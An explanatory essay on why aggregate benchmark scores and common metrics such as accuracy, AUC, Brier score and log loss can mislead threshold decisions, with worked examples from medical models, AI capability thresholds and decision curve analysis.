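# Why aggregate benchmark scores mislead when deployment is a threshold decision

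## Scores, thresholds and the decision to deploy

An aggregate score, such as "84% on a science test", is one number that averages or combines an AI system's results over many test items, tasks or thresholds. A threshold decision is a choice between two actions that depends on whether a quantity is above or below a set line. Examples include whether to release a model, block a message or operate on a patient. Aggregate scores often guide such decisions because they are easy to produce and compare. But most of the items behind an average can lie far from the line, where the right decision is clear. A system can do well on all of those items and be wrong about most of the cases close to the line, with little effect on its average.

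### Benchmarks and averages

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers, and each question or problem in it is a test item. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls the set of tasks an "evaluation" and mentions that others call it a benchmark.

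Evaluators often report only the proportion of correct outputs across all items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities this figure can estimate. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on these exact items, and "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate precisely, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population. Both measures average over easy and hard questions.

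In NIST's data, a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, one made of word problems about small tables and the other of arguments to judge valid or invalid. On the table problems, the models answered a given question fairly consistently across repeated attempts, but some questions were much harder for them than others. The logic problems were more alike in difficulty, but the models' answers to each one varied more. Somebody who has to act on a single answer therefore faces a different risk in each task, even though the average scores are about the same.

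Averages are also a weak basis for ranking models that score close together. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, compared up to twenty leading models, pair by pair, on each of ten public benchmarks. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the higher mean had a lead that was more than negligible relative to the variation between tasks, whether it won on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether it would still lead if any fifth of the tasks were removed. In more than half of the pairs, the leader failed at least one check. Passing all three is a demanding standard, and Oh does not treat a failure as disqualifying. Still, on a 57-subject knowledge test, failures were most common among the top ten models, which buyers and regulators are most likely to be looking at.

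A model can score low for reasons other than inability. Testers who read the transcripts may find that it misread its instructions, made formatting errors or quietly refused to answer, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that aggregate metrics may not show such failures. In tests for a dangerous ability, refusal and inability call for different responses, because some users will find a way around a refusal. Benchmarks are still useful. NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, while accepting that they cannot meet every objective.

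### Model-level and case-level decisions

In a model-level decision, a company asks whether a whole model has crossed a capability threshold. This is a level of dangerous ability at which the company's safety framework requires it to strengthen its safeguards or halt. In its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

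Aggregate scores can inform a deployment decision when the model is far from the threshold. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older one that its developer judged safe to release, the developer has fair grounds for thinking the new one is safe too, and even a large measurement error would not change the answer. This inference is weaker near the threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, small benchmark gains there could correspond to meaningful progress towards the ability of concern.

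In a case-level decision, a classifier or a model sorts cases one at a time. A classifier puts each case into one of two groups, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a cut-off. Its operating point is the cut-off used in practice, together with the error rates at that cut-off. For example, ChatGPT's age predictor estimates whether a user is under 18, and OpenAI chose to give the under-18 version to anyone whose age remains in doubt (*Building towards age prediction*). A language model that can either answer a question or say "I don't know" also sorts cases.

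The operator of a filter that handles a million messages can estimate its error rates by checking a sample. But a company may decide whether to deploy a given model only once, and a single decision, right or wrong, has no error rate to estimate.

### Errors, cut-offs and costs

ADNEX, a medical model, illustrates most of the terms. It estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which doctors can use to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) analysed its results for 894 women.

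A false positive is a case that a classifier wrongly flags, such as a woman with a benign tumour whose estimate leads to advanced surgery. A false negative is a case that it misses, such as a woman with a malignant tumour whose estimate leads to conservative surgery. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive. Of the 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, a base rate of 49%.

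Many base rates are low, which makes accuracy easy to inflate. If one person in a hundred has a disease, a program that declares everybody healthy is right 99% of the time but finds none of the people who have it. The clinical guide *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* gives this as a reason to distrust overall accuracy in screening for rare conditions. A low base rate also makes a flag less likely to be correct. Suppose a test catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. If 500 of 1,000 people are ill, it flags 450 ill people and 50 healthy ones. If only 10 are ill, it flags 9 ill people and 99 healthy ones.

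Moving the cut-off trades one error for the other. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of true cases caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off. If surgeons lowered the ADNEX cut-off from 40% to 5%, they would move along the curve, finding more cancers but performing more needless advanced operations. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. For ADNEX it was 0.91, so a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour would have a higher estimate than a randomly chosen woman with a benign tumour about 91 times in 100.

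A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often events occur. If a hundred women each receive an estimate of 20% and about twenty of them have cancer, the model is well calibrated at that level. A model with a high AUC can still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, because the order of the patients would stay the same. No estimate would then exceed 1%, and a surgeon who followed a 10% cut-off would choose conservative surgery for every woman with cancer.

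A cut-off like 10% rests on the cost ratio, *c*, which is the cost of a false positive divided by the summed costs of a false positive and a false negative. Doctors who use the 10% cut-off accept up to nine needless advanced operations for each one that treats a cancer. They are in effect counting a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless operation, so *c* = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. To see why the cut-off equals *c*, let *p* be the probability of cancer, and scale the two costs so that they sum to one. Advanced surgery then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c* and conservative surgery has an expected cost of *p*(1 − *c*), so advanced surgery has the lower expected cost exactly when *p* is greater than *c*. People can disagree about *c* without disagreeing about the model. Clinicians from several countries arrived at cut-offs for ADNEX from 5% to 40%, which means accepting nineteen false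 positives per true positive at 5% and three for every two at 40%.

The right operating point depends on what happens after the decision. The review *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* argues that, in eye disease, a tool that only marks patients for closer watching can tolerate false alarms, while one that recommends surgery needs a much higher share of its flags to be correct. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it defaults to the teen version of ChatGPT, because it treats putting a child in the adult version as a worse mistake than putting an adult in the teen version. Some adults are misclassified as a result. TechRadar reported in *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* that users were stuck in teen mode and that some might have to submit an official ID or a selfie video to get out.

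Accuracy counts both errors equally, which fixes the cost ratio *c* at one half. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, call this unrealistic for most uses. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for classifiers at the machine learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, while AUC was more common at the health conference CHIL.

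The same arithmetic applies to a language model's choice between answering and abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold in the test instructions, which would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* at 75%, a mistake loses three points, so answering when exactly 75% sure has an expected score of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as abstaining. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is equivalent to setting *t* at zero, so a wrong guess scores no worse than "I don't know".

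A model can have an operating point that nobody chose. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B, a language model from Google, could abstain but was given no threshold for doing so. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at 38.6% confidence, and above that it mostly answered. Under the scoring rule just described, this cut-off would be right only if the penalty for a mistake were about 0.63 points, less than the reward for a correct answer. That penalty looks far too low for a medical or legal question.

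### Two models on one test

Suppose a company tests two models on 1,000 tasks. Most are easy, 250 are medium, and 50 are threshold-level, meaning they require about as much skill as the dangerous ability the company is worried about. The company's rule is that a model has crossed the threshold if it solves at least half of those 50.

| Tasks | Number | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|---|
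| Easy | 700 | 686 (98%) | 630 (90%) |
| Medium | 250 | 150 (60%) | 175 (70%) |
| Threshold-level | 50 | 2 (4%) | 30 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 838 (83.8%) | 835 (83.5%) |

Model A has the higher average, but only model B meets the 50% rule. No cut-off on the overall score can select B alone, because any cut-off low enough to include B, at 83.5%, also includes A. A ranks higher because easy tasks make up 70% of the test. Its 8-point lead on those tasks adds 5.6 points to its overall margin, while B's 56-point lead on the threshold-level tasks reduces that margin by only 2.8 points. If the three groups had counted equally, A would have averaged 54% and B 73%, so the order of the two models depends on how many easy questions the test's builders happened to include.

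*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) states the problem in general terms. A benchmark assigns evidence to each system, and a deployment rule assigns an action. If two systems produce the same evidence but require different actions, that evidence can't determine the right action, however precisely it is measured. Models A and B are almost such a pair when the overall score is the only evidence, because their scores are within 0.3 points of each other, but the row for threshold-level tasks clearly separates them.

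The numbers here are invented, and real models may not differ so sharply. Developers often choose tests of general reasoning because they expect scores on them to correlate with ability in specialised fields. Where that correlation is strong, pairs like A and B will be rare.

### Kinds of evidence

Decision theory can prove what a metric rewards, given the costs and probabilities. It can show, for example, that the best cut-off for a calibrated classifier equals the cost ratio, but not how often a popular metric leads real users to the wrong choice.

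Controlled experiments can show that a good score and a bad decision occur together, and how large the gap is under known conditions. In one experiment from *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, prediction intervals contained the true value 94.98% of the time for the quantity the benchmark measured, but 10.07% of the time for a quantity that mattered in deployment and that the benchmark left out. However, the experimenter sets the conditions, so applying such results to a given deployment still requires an argument that the deployment resembles them.

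Measurement studies, such as Oh's comparison of leaderboards, examine how noisy a score is, how much it depends on the mix of tasks, and how precisely it can place a model relative to a threshold. They provide little information about harm, since an unreliable ranking causes no harm until somebody acts on it.

Errors made by systems already in use are evidence of how a real cut-off performs, but often only one kind of error is visible. Adults whom ChatGPT's age predictor classifies as teenagers have good reason to complain, while a fourteen-year-old classified as an adult has none. Complaints alone would therefore make the predictor look overcautious even if it missed many children.

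AI companies' records show what evidence they used to decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, and what they did when the tests were inconclusive. It is much harder to learn whether a company decided correctly, because if it adds safeguards and nothing bad happens, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous.

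## What accuracy, AUC, Brier score and log loss average over

The overall score on a test averages over tasks. The common metrics for classifiers and probability forecasts also average over the relative costs of the two kinds of error, which is harder to notice because costs don't appear in the metrics' usual definitions. Flores and colleagues treat each metric as a weighted average of regret and show that the metrics differ only in how they weight cost ratios. A forecaster can therefore do better on average but worse at the cost ratio a particular user has.

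### Regret at one cost ratio

Regret is the average cost of a classifier's errors, counted from perfect decisions as zero. For a user who acts on every case that scores above *c*, it is

*R*(*c*) = *c*(1 − π)(1 − *F*₀(*c*)) + (1 − *c*)π*F*₁(*c*)

Here *c* is the cost ratio. The two costs sum to one, so a false positive costs *c* and a false negative costs 1 − *c*. The base rate is π, so 1 − π is the share of cases that are negative. *F*₀(*c*) is the share of negatives that score at or below *c*, which the user correctly leaves alone, so 1 − *F*₀(*c*) is the false positive rate. *F*₁(*c*) is the share of positives that score at or below *c*, which is the false negative rate. The first term is the cost per case of false positives, and the second is the cost per case of false negatives.

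The formula puts the cut-off at *c* because, as in the ADNEX example, that is the best cut-off for calibrated forecasts. Flores and colleagues prove this from the formula itself. They allow any cut-off *t* and set the derivative of regret with respect to *t* to zero, which gives

π*f*₁(*t*) / (π*f*₁(*t*) + (1 − π)*f*₀(*t*)) = *c*

where *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the densities of the scores of negatives and positives. The left side is the share of positives among cases that score *t*. Calibration means that this share is *t* itself, so *t* = *c*.

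If the forecasts are badly calibrated, *c* is no longer the best cut-off, but the formula still gives the regret of a user who treats them as well calibrated. For example, if the ADNEX estimates were divided by 100, a surgeon who still used the 10% cut-off would have a regret of 0.9 × 0.49, or about 0.44, while advanced surgery for all 894 women would have a regret of only about 0.05.

The formula also requires the base rate to be the same in testing and in use, and the total harm to be the sum of the harm from each case. The second condition fails when there is a quota, such as when a hospital has ten intensive-care beds and more than ten patients score above the cut-off.

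### Accuracy

When *c* is one half, every error costs one half, so the regret *R* is half the error rate and accuracy is 1 − 2*R*. A classifier with a regret of 0.1 at that cost ratio is 80% accurate.

Treating a missed case and a needless treatment as equally harmful can imply odd value judgments. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer, where a missed case may end in death and treatment may cause erectile dysfunction. A treated man risks the side effect whether or not he had cancer, so the extra harm from missing a cancer is the harm of death minus the harm of the side effect. If that difference equals the harm of a needless treatment, then erectile dysfunction is half as bad as death. Few patients would agree, and those who disagreed would not all choose the same ratio.

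### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Log loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.3, the Brier score for that case is 0.7² = 0.49 and the log loss is −ln 0.3, about 1.20. Lower is better for both, and neither needs a cut-off.

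Their link to regret is easiest to see in a single case. Suppose many users see the same forecast *s*, and their cost ratios *c* are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the case turns out negative, every user with a cost ratio below *s* has acted needlessly and loses *c*, while the others lose nothing. The average loss is the integral of *c* from 0 to *s*, which is *s*²/2. If the case turns out positive, every user with a cost ratio of *s* or more has failed to act and loses 1 − *c*, so the average loss is (1 − *s*)²/2. The Brier score for the case is twice the average loss, which is *s*² for a negative and (1 − *s*)² for a positive. Averaged over all cases, the Brier score is therefore twice the uniform average of *R*(*c*).

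Published versions of this result sometimes omit the factor of 2. The main text of Flores and colleagues equates the Brier score with average regret, but the proof in their appendix ends with twice the average. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, also find that the area under the regret curve is half the Brier score. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) equates expected loss with the Brier score without the factor of 2, which is correct if the two costs sum to two instead of one. The factor never changes which forecaster ranks higher, but it matters when converting a Brier score into money or lives.

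Log loss comes from the same calculation with a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) on each cost ratio *c*. For a negative case the *c* cancels, and the integral of 1/(1 − *c*) from 0 to *s* is −ln(1 − *s*), which is the log loss for that case. For a positive case the 1 − *c* cancels, and the integral of 1/*c* from *s* to 1 is −ln *s*, which is again the log loss.

The weight in log loss is 4 at *c* = 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 and about 101 at 0.01. Values of *c* between 0.01 and 0.1, where a miss is 9 to 99 times as bad as a false alarm, get slightly more total weight in log loss than values between 0.5 and 0.9. In the Brier score they get less than a quarter as much. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares the two weightings and points out that they can rank forecasts differently. It also notes that the weights in log loss have no finite total. As a result, a forecaster who gives a probability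 of zero to something that then happens has an infinite log loss, but a Brier score of only 1 for that case.

Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, studied how to mark tests in which students state how probable they think each answer is. They gave a method for generating a practically unlimited number of marking schemes under which a student gets the best expected score only by reporting honest probabilities. Such schemes are now called proper scoring rules. Savage (1971) showed that all of them can be built from convex functions. Schervish, in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), interpreted them as sums over decisions. Under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted combination of the losses at each cost ratio, and every such combination with non-negative weights is a proper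 scoring rule.

The imaginary users help explain why honesty is best. If a forecaster believes *p* but states *s*, only users whose cost ratios lie between *p* and *s* act differently, and by the forecaster's own beliefs, each of them now takes the worse action. The false statement helps no user, so it can't improve a weighted total across users.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) describes an urn with a red, a green and a blue ball, from which somebody draws one at random. If the score is the total absolute error, a person who gives each colour a probability of one third is off by 2/3 on the colour drawn and 1/3 on each of the others, or 4/3 in all. A person who gives every colour a probability of zero is off by only 1, so they score better even though one of the colours must be drawn.

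Many scores are proper, and Levinstein argues that the choice among them should reflect the decisions a person expects to face. Somebody who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain may not yet know whether they will be deciding to carry an umbrella, drive instead of walk, or take a bet. Spreading a score's weight over many cost ratios suits that person much better than it suits a user who already knows the decision.

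### Two forecasters in opposite order

Suppose 4,000 cases fall into four equal groups, with true risks of 0.05, 0.15, 0.5 and 0.9. Forecaster P predicts the true risk for each of the two low-risk groups but predicts the average, 0.7, for both high-risk groups. Forecaster Q predicts the average, 0.10, for both low-risk groups and the true risk for each high-risk group. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the base rate is 40%.

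For a user with a cost ratio of 0.12, a miss is about seven times as bad as a false alarm. With P's forecasts, this user acts on every group except the one at 0.05, which produces 50 misses and 1,450 false alarms. The cost is 50 × 0.88 + 1,450 × 0.12 = 218, or 0.0545 per case. With Q's forecasts, the user acts only on the two high-risk groups, which produces 200 misses and 600 false alarms, at a cost of 248, or 0.062 per case.

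| Metric | P | Q | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a cut-off of 0.5 | 80% | 80% | Tie |
| AUC | 0.826 | 0.865 | Q |
| Brier score | 0.149 | 0.130 | Q |
| Log loss | 0.461 | 0.417 | Q |
| Regret at *c* = 0.12 | 0.0545 | 0.062 | P |

Q scores better than P on AUC, the Brier score and log loss, but this user should choose P. Without a forecast, the user would act on everybody, at a cost of 0.072. P saves 0.0175 of that and Q saves 0.010, so choosing Q gives up 0.0075, more than two-fifths of what P would save.

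Measuring accuracy at the user's own cut-off would not help, because accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad even when the cut-off matches the user's costs. At 0.12, P's forecasts lead to 1,500 errors and Q's to 800, so P is 62.5% accurate and Q is 80%.

A graph of regret against the cost ratio shows where each forecaster is better. Ehm and colleagues call it a Murphy diagram, after Murphy, who drew similar curves for weather forecasts in the 1970s. The horizontal axis is the cost ratio *c*, from 0 to 1, and each forecaster has a curve, where lower is better. The curves for P and Q both start at zero, because when false positives cost nothing the user can act on everybody. They rise together until *c* reaches 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.15, Q's curve is higher, by at most 0.0125. The curves coincide from 0.15 to 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.9, P's curve is higher, and the gap reaches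 0.05 at 0.7. Above 0.9, the curves fall together to zero.

The area between the curves is 0.000625 where P is better and 0.01 where Q is better. Doubling the difference between these areas gives 0.01875, the difference between the unrounded Brier scores. Q's advantage counts sixteen times as much as P's in the Brier score and about seven times as much in log loss, which weights low cost ratios more heavily. Neither weighting is relevant to the user at 0.12. Bounded versions of these scores avoid the problem by averaging only over cost ratios that a user might plausibly have.

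### The dispute over AUC

Everyone in this dispute accepts AUC as a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, but they disagree about using it to measure the quality of decisions.

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) shows that AUC is also an average of regret, for users who always choose the best cut-off for their costs. For a calibrated classifier, AUC equals 1 minus the average regret divided by 2π(1 − π). The problem is that this average takes its cost ratios, *c*, from the classifier's own scores. If a classifier gives many cases a score of 0.7, its regret at *c* = 0.7 determines much of its AUC.

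P's AUC depends on its regret at cost ratios of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.7, weighted 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Q's depends on its regret at 0.10, 0.5 and 0.9, weighted 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The weighted averages are 0.08375 for P and 0.065 for Q, and dividing each by 0.48 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the AUCs in the table. The two AUCs have no cost ratio in common. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights. How bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless operation depends on the patients and should not change when a hospital tries a different classifier.

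Hand proposes the H measure instead, which applies one distribution of cost ratios to every classifier. Researchers who know something about the costs should supply their own distribution. The default puts most of its weight near one half, so it gives low cost ratios even less weight than the Brier score does, and it would also favour Q.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the incoherence comes from assuming that users always choose the best cut-off. They consider this too optimistic, because many users have never seen a ROC curve and the best cut-off on one set of data may not be the best on the next. They instead consider a user who picks a case at random and uses its score as the cut-off, and whose cost ratio is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This user's expected loss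 falls linearly as AUC rises, under assumptions that are the same for every classifier.

The reply does show that AUC can be a coherent average, but the user it describes chooses a cut-off without regard to costs and has a higher expected loss as a result. When the two costs sum to two, as in Flach and colleagues' paper, P's expected loss for such a user is 0.344 and Q's is 0.325. For users who set the cut-off equal to their cost ratio, the losses on the same scale are the Brier scores, 0.149 and 0.130. Even a classifier that ranks every positive above every negative has an expected loss of one quarter under random cut-offs, if the two classes are equally common. Flach and colleagues themselves suggest a different measure, the area under a curve of minimum loss, for anyone considering only the best cut-offs. An operator who has worked out the cost of each error and set a cut-off accordingly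 is not the user for whom AUC is coherent, so Hand's objection still seems to hold for threshold decisions.

AUC is better suited to decisions with a quota. If a hospital will give its intensive-care beds to the patients with the highest scores, only the order of the patients matters. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC for such cases when the number of places is unknown or varies, and counting the true positives among the chosen patients when the number is fixed.

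### Which metrics researchers report

The survey of 2024 conference papers by Flores and colleagues suggests which averages researchers rely on. Among papers with binary classifiers, about 56% at ICML and 61% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 79% reported AUC and 34% accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers, and fewer than 5% at ICML, reported proper scoring rules such as the Brier score and log loss. This is a little odd, since developers routinely train classifiers, and pretrain language models, by minimising log loss, but often use another metric to compare the finished models.

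The researchers used Claude 3.5 Haiku to extract the metrics. They then used a stronger model to recheck the papers that Haiku had identified as containing binary classifiers, which confirmed the pattern, and checked a handful by hand. They found the results good for accuracy and AUC, but deciding whether a paper used precision or recall as a metric or only mentioned it was sometimes a judgement call. The stronger model also classified nearly all the decisions in these papers as independent of one another, which would make AUC a poor fit for most of them. The researchers left that result out of their summary because the classification required more complex reasoning.

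The survey covers what authors report at three academic conferences. A company might read an accuracy figure in a paper and then choose its classifier by some other method, so these percentages don't measure how many deployment decisions are based on accuracy or AUC.

### When the order can reverse

The example of P and Q proves that a classifier can have a better average score and still lead to a worse decision. Neither the example nor any derivation can show how often this happens, because that depends on which classifiers people compare and which cost ratios they have.

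A reversal is impossible for some pairs of forecasters. Ehm and colleagues cite a result by Holzmann and Eulert about two forecasters who each make ideal use of their information. If one has at least the information the other has, its regret is no higher at any cost ratio. In the example, a forecaster who separated all four groups would never do worse than P or Q. The order of P and Q reverses because each can make a distinction that the other can't. Poor calibration can also cause reversals. The guarantee will seldom apply to two AI models from different developers, because real forecasters are rarely ideal and the models may well have different strengths.

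The data on real and realistic forecasters are mixed. Ehm and colleagues examined ten artificial forecasters, designed to resemble members of the public who had predicted world events in an online survey. One forecaster was at least as good as the other at every cost ratio in only three of the 45 pairs. One of the ten was best over a wide range of cost ratios, but four others were each the sole best at some ratios. With only 21 events, though, chance could make many curves cross. In another comparison, professional economists forecasting US recessions over 186 quarters had lower regret than a statistical model at every cost ratio, so any proper scoring rule would have picked the right forecaster for every user. The economists' lead was clearly larger than chance only at low cost ratios.

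Hand expects ROC curves to cross often, because researchers tend to improve classifiers in small steps and so compare similar ones. He cites a 1998 study by Provost and colleagues, who compared several classifiers on ten datasets and found that on only one dataset did a single classifier have the best curve throughout. This test is demanding, because a classifier fails it if any rival is better over even a short stretch of the curve. The result also doesn't show whether the curves crossed at cut-offs that anybody would use.

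A good Brier score does at least limit how bad a calibrated forecaster can be at any one cost ratio. For a fixed cut-off, expected cost is a straight line in *c*. Users of a calibrated forecaster always get the lowest of these lines, so the regret curve is concave and is zero at both ends. The area under the curve is therefore at least that of a triangle with the same base and its peak at any point on the curve. This means that regret at any cost ratio is at most twice the area, and twice the area is the Brier score. The limit is of little use when *c* is small. Q's Brier score limits its regret at *c* = 0.12 to at most 0.13, but a user could guarantee 0.072 by ignoring Q and acting on everybody.

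## Scores restricted to the thresholds that matter

A user who knows roughly how bad one kind of error is compared with the other can restrict the score to the relevant cut-offs. Net benefit is calculated at one cut-off at a time, while bounded versions of the Brier score and log loss average over a short interval of cut-offs.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, AUC and calibration did not directly show whether a model was worth using in a clinic, and a full analysis of every outcome was too unwieldy for routine work. Their method starts from the threshold probability *t*, the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would choose treatment. For someone who weighs the costs consistently, *t* equals the cost ratio *c*. As *Decision curve analysis*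 explains, the method uses *t* twice, to decide which patients count as positive and to set the penalty for a false positive:

NB(*t*) = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of patients, TP the number of true positives and FP the number of false positives. At a threshold of 10%, each false positive cancels one ninth of a true positive.

At the cut-off of 0.12 from the earlier example, forecaster P finds 1,550 true positives among 4,000 cases and raises 1,450 false alarms. P's net benefit is 0.3875 − 0.3625 × 0.136, or 0.338, which is as good as finding 338 true positives per thousand cases with no false alarms. Q's net benefit is 0.330.

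A decision curve plots net benefit against *t* for each model and for two defaults, treating everybody and treating nobody. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero, and treating everybody has 0.318 in this example. At any threshold where a model's curve falls below either default, a user would do better without the model. The curve can also settle conflicts between other metrics. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models of prostate cancer risk, one of which had the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't choose between the models from those two facts alone, but can compare their net benefit, which reflects both ranking and calibration.

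Flores and colleagues show that net benefit is regret rescaled and shifted, NB(*c*) = π − *R*(*c*)/(1 − *c*), where π is the base rate. The two measures therefore rank models in the same order at any one cost ratio *c*.

### The dispute over the Brier score

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, considered a disease that affects 20% of patients, is fatal if missed and can be cured with a mild treatment. One test catches 95% of cases but clears only 50% of healthy people. The other catches 50% of cases and clears 95% of healthy people. Doctors should clearly prefer the sensitive test, and at a 5% threshold its net benefit is 0.169, against 0.098 for the specific test. But if a positive result counts as a forecast of 100% and a negative result as 0%, the specific test has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.14 against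 0.41. Replacing these extremes with the actual risk after each result narrows the gap, but the specific test still scores better, 0.117 against 0.139.

Their figures for a 20% threshold, where the two tests have the same net benefit, show why. If doctors always follow the result, the sensitive test is better at every cost ratio below 0.2 and the specific test is better at every ratio above it. The Brier score gives four-fifths of its weight to ratios above 0.2, which nobody treating this disease would use.

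Miscalibration can cause the same problem. Assel and colleagues compared two models with equal AUCs, one that overestimated risk and one that underestimated it. The overestimating model had the worse Brier score, 0.171 against 0.154, but the higher net benefit at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%. These scenarios were constructed, but they also cite a published comparison of rules for diagnosing Zika. A rule that caught 81% of cases and cleared 58% of people without the disease had a much worse Brier score than one that caught 29% and cleared 97%.

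Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives a smaller example. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecast of 0% gets the lower, better expected Brier score, 0.1 against 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%. Yet users with cost ratios below 0.1 should act, and only the 25% forecast would lead them to. Hoessly recommends reporting calibration and clinical utility alongside the Brier score. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, similarly criticize the F score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases caught. In their cancer example, the usual version was highest for a more specific test, although missing a cancer was the worse error.

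Assel and colleagues accept the Brier score as a general measure of forecast quality and use it in the early stages of building models, but they object to using it to choose a test for the clinic. Flores and colleagues largely accept this criticism but argue that the fault lies in averaging over the full range from 0 to 1, and that a Brier score averaged over only plausible cost ratios would avoid it.

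### The bounded Brier score

Suppose users' cost ratios are spread evenly between *a* and *b*, and all users see the forecast *s*. Let *s*′ be *s* clipped to this interval, so that a forecast below *a* becomes *a* and one above *b* becomes *b*. Clipping changes no user's decision, apart from ties at the ends, because every user's cut-off lies within the interval.

The derivation of the full Brier score then carries over, with *a* and *b* as the limits instead of 0 and 1. A negative case costs these users the integral of *c* from *a* to *s*′, which is (*s*′² − *a*²)/2. A positive case costs them the integral of 1 − *c* from *s*′ to *b*, which is ((1 − *s*′)² − (1 − *b*)²)/2. In both cases, the total is half the difference between two squared errors, that of the clipped forecast and that of a perfect forecast after clipping. Dividing by the width of the interval and averaging over all cases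 gives

average regret = [mean of (*y* − *s*′)² − mean of (*y* − *y*′)²] / (2(*b* − *a*))

where *y* is the outcome, 0 or 1, and *y*′ is the outcome clipped to the interval. As with the full Brier score, Flores and colleagues' main text omits the 2. They derive a bounded log loss in the same way, but the printed formula has its sign reversed, so anyone implementing it should check that better forecasts get lower scores.

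Clipping to the interval from 0.05 to 0.20 changes P's forecasts for the four groups to 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.20, and Q's to 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20. Q had the better full Brier score because it separated the groups with risks of 0.5 and 0.9. That advantage disappears after clipping, because every user with a threshold in this interval should act on both groups.

| Interval 0.05 to 0.20 | P | Q | Act on everybody |
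|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of clipped forecasts | 0.27375 | 0.27500 | 0.28000 |
| Brier score of clipped outcomes | 0.25750 | 0.25750 | 0.25750 |
| Difference | 0.01625 | 0.01750 | 0.02250 |
| Average regret (difference ÷ 0.3) | 0.0542 | 0.0583 | 0.0750 |

P now beats Q. Compared with acting on everybody, P saves 0.0208 per case and Q saves 0.0167, so P's forecasts are worth a quarter more to these users. P also has the better bounded log loss.

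Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data on breast cancer risk. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is high enough, but proposed thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. They compared three ordinary models with a fourth trained for a 2% decision threshold. Across the full range of thresholds, the fourth model was the worst, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, it was the best, with bounded scores about a fifth lower than theirs. Moderate changes to the ends of the interval did not alter the ranking.

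The evaluator still has to choose the range of thresholds, and the reasons for the choice can be weak. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* tested thresholds from 5% to 20% because these were above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8–3.5% but below the point where failing to intervene would be unreasonable. Unlike the upper limit, the lower limit is based on how common bleeding is rather than on a judgement about harm. If the intervention is only closer observation, it might be worthwhile even at a risk of 2%.

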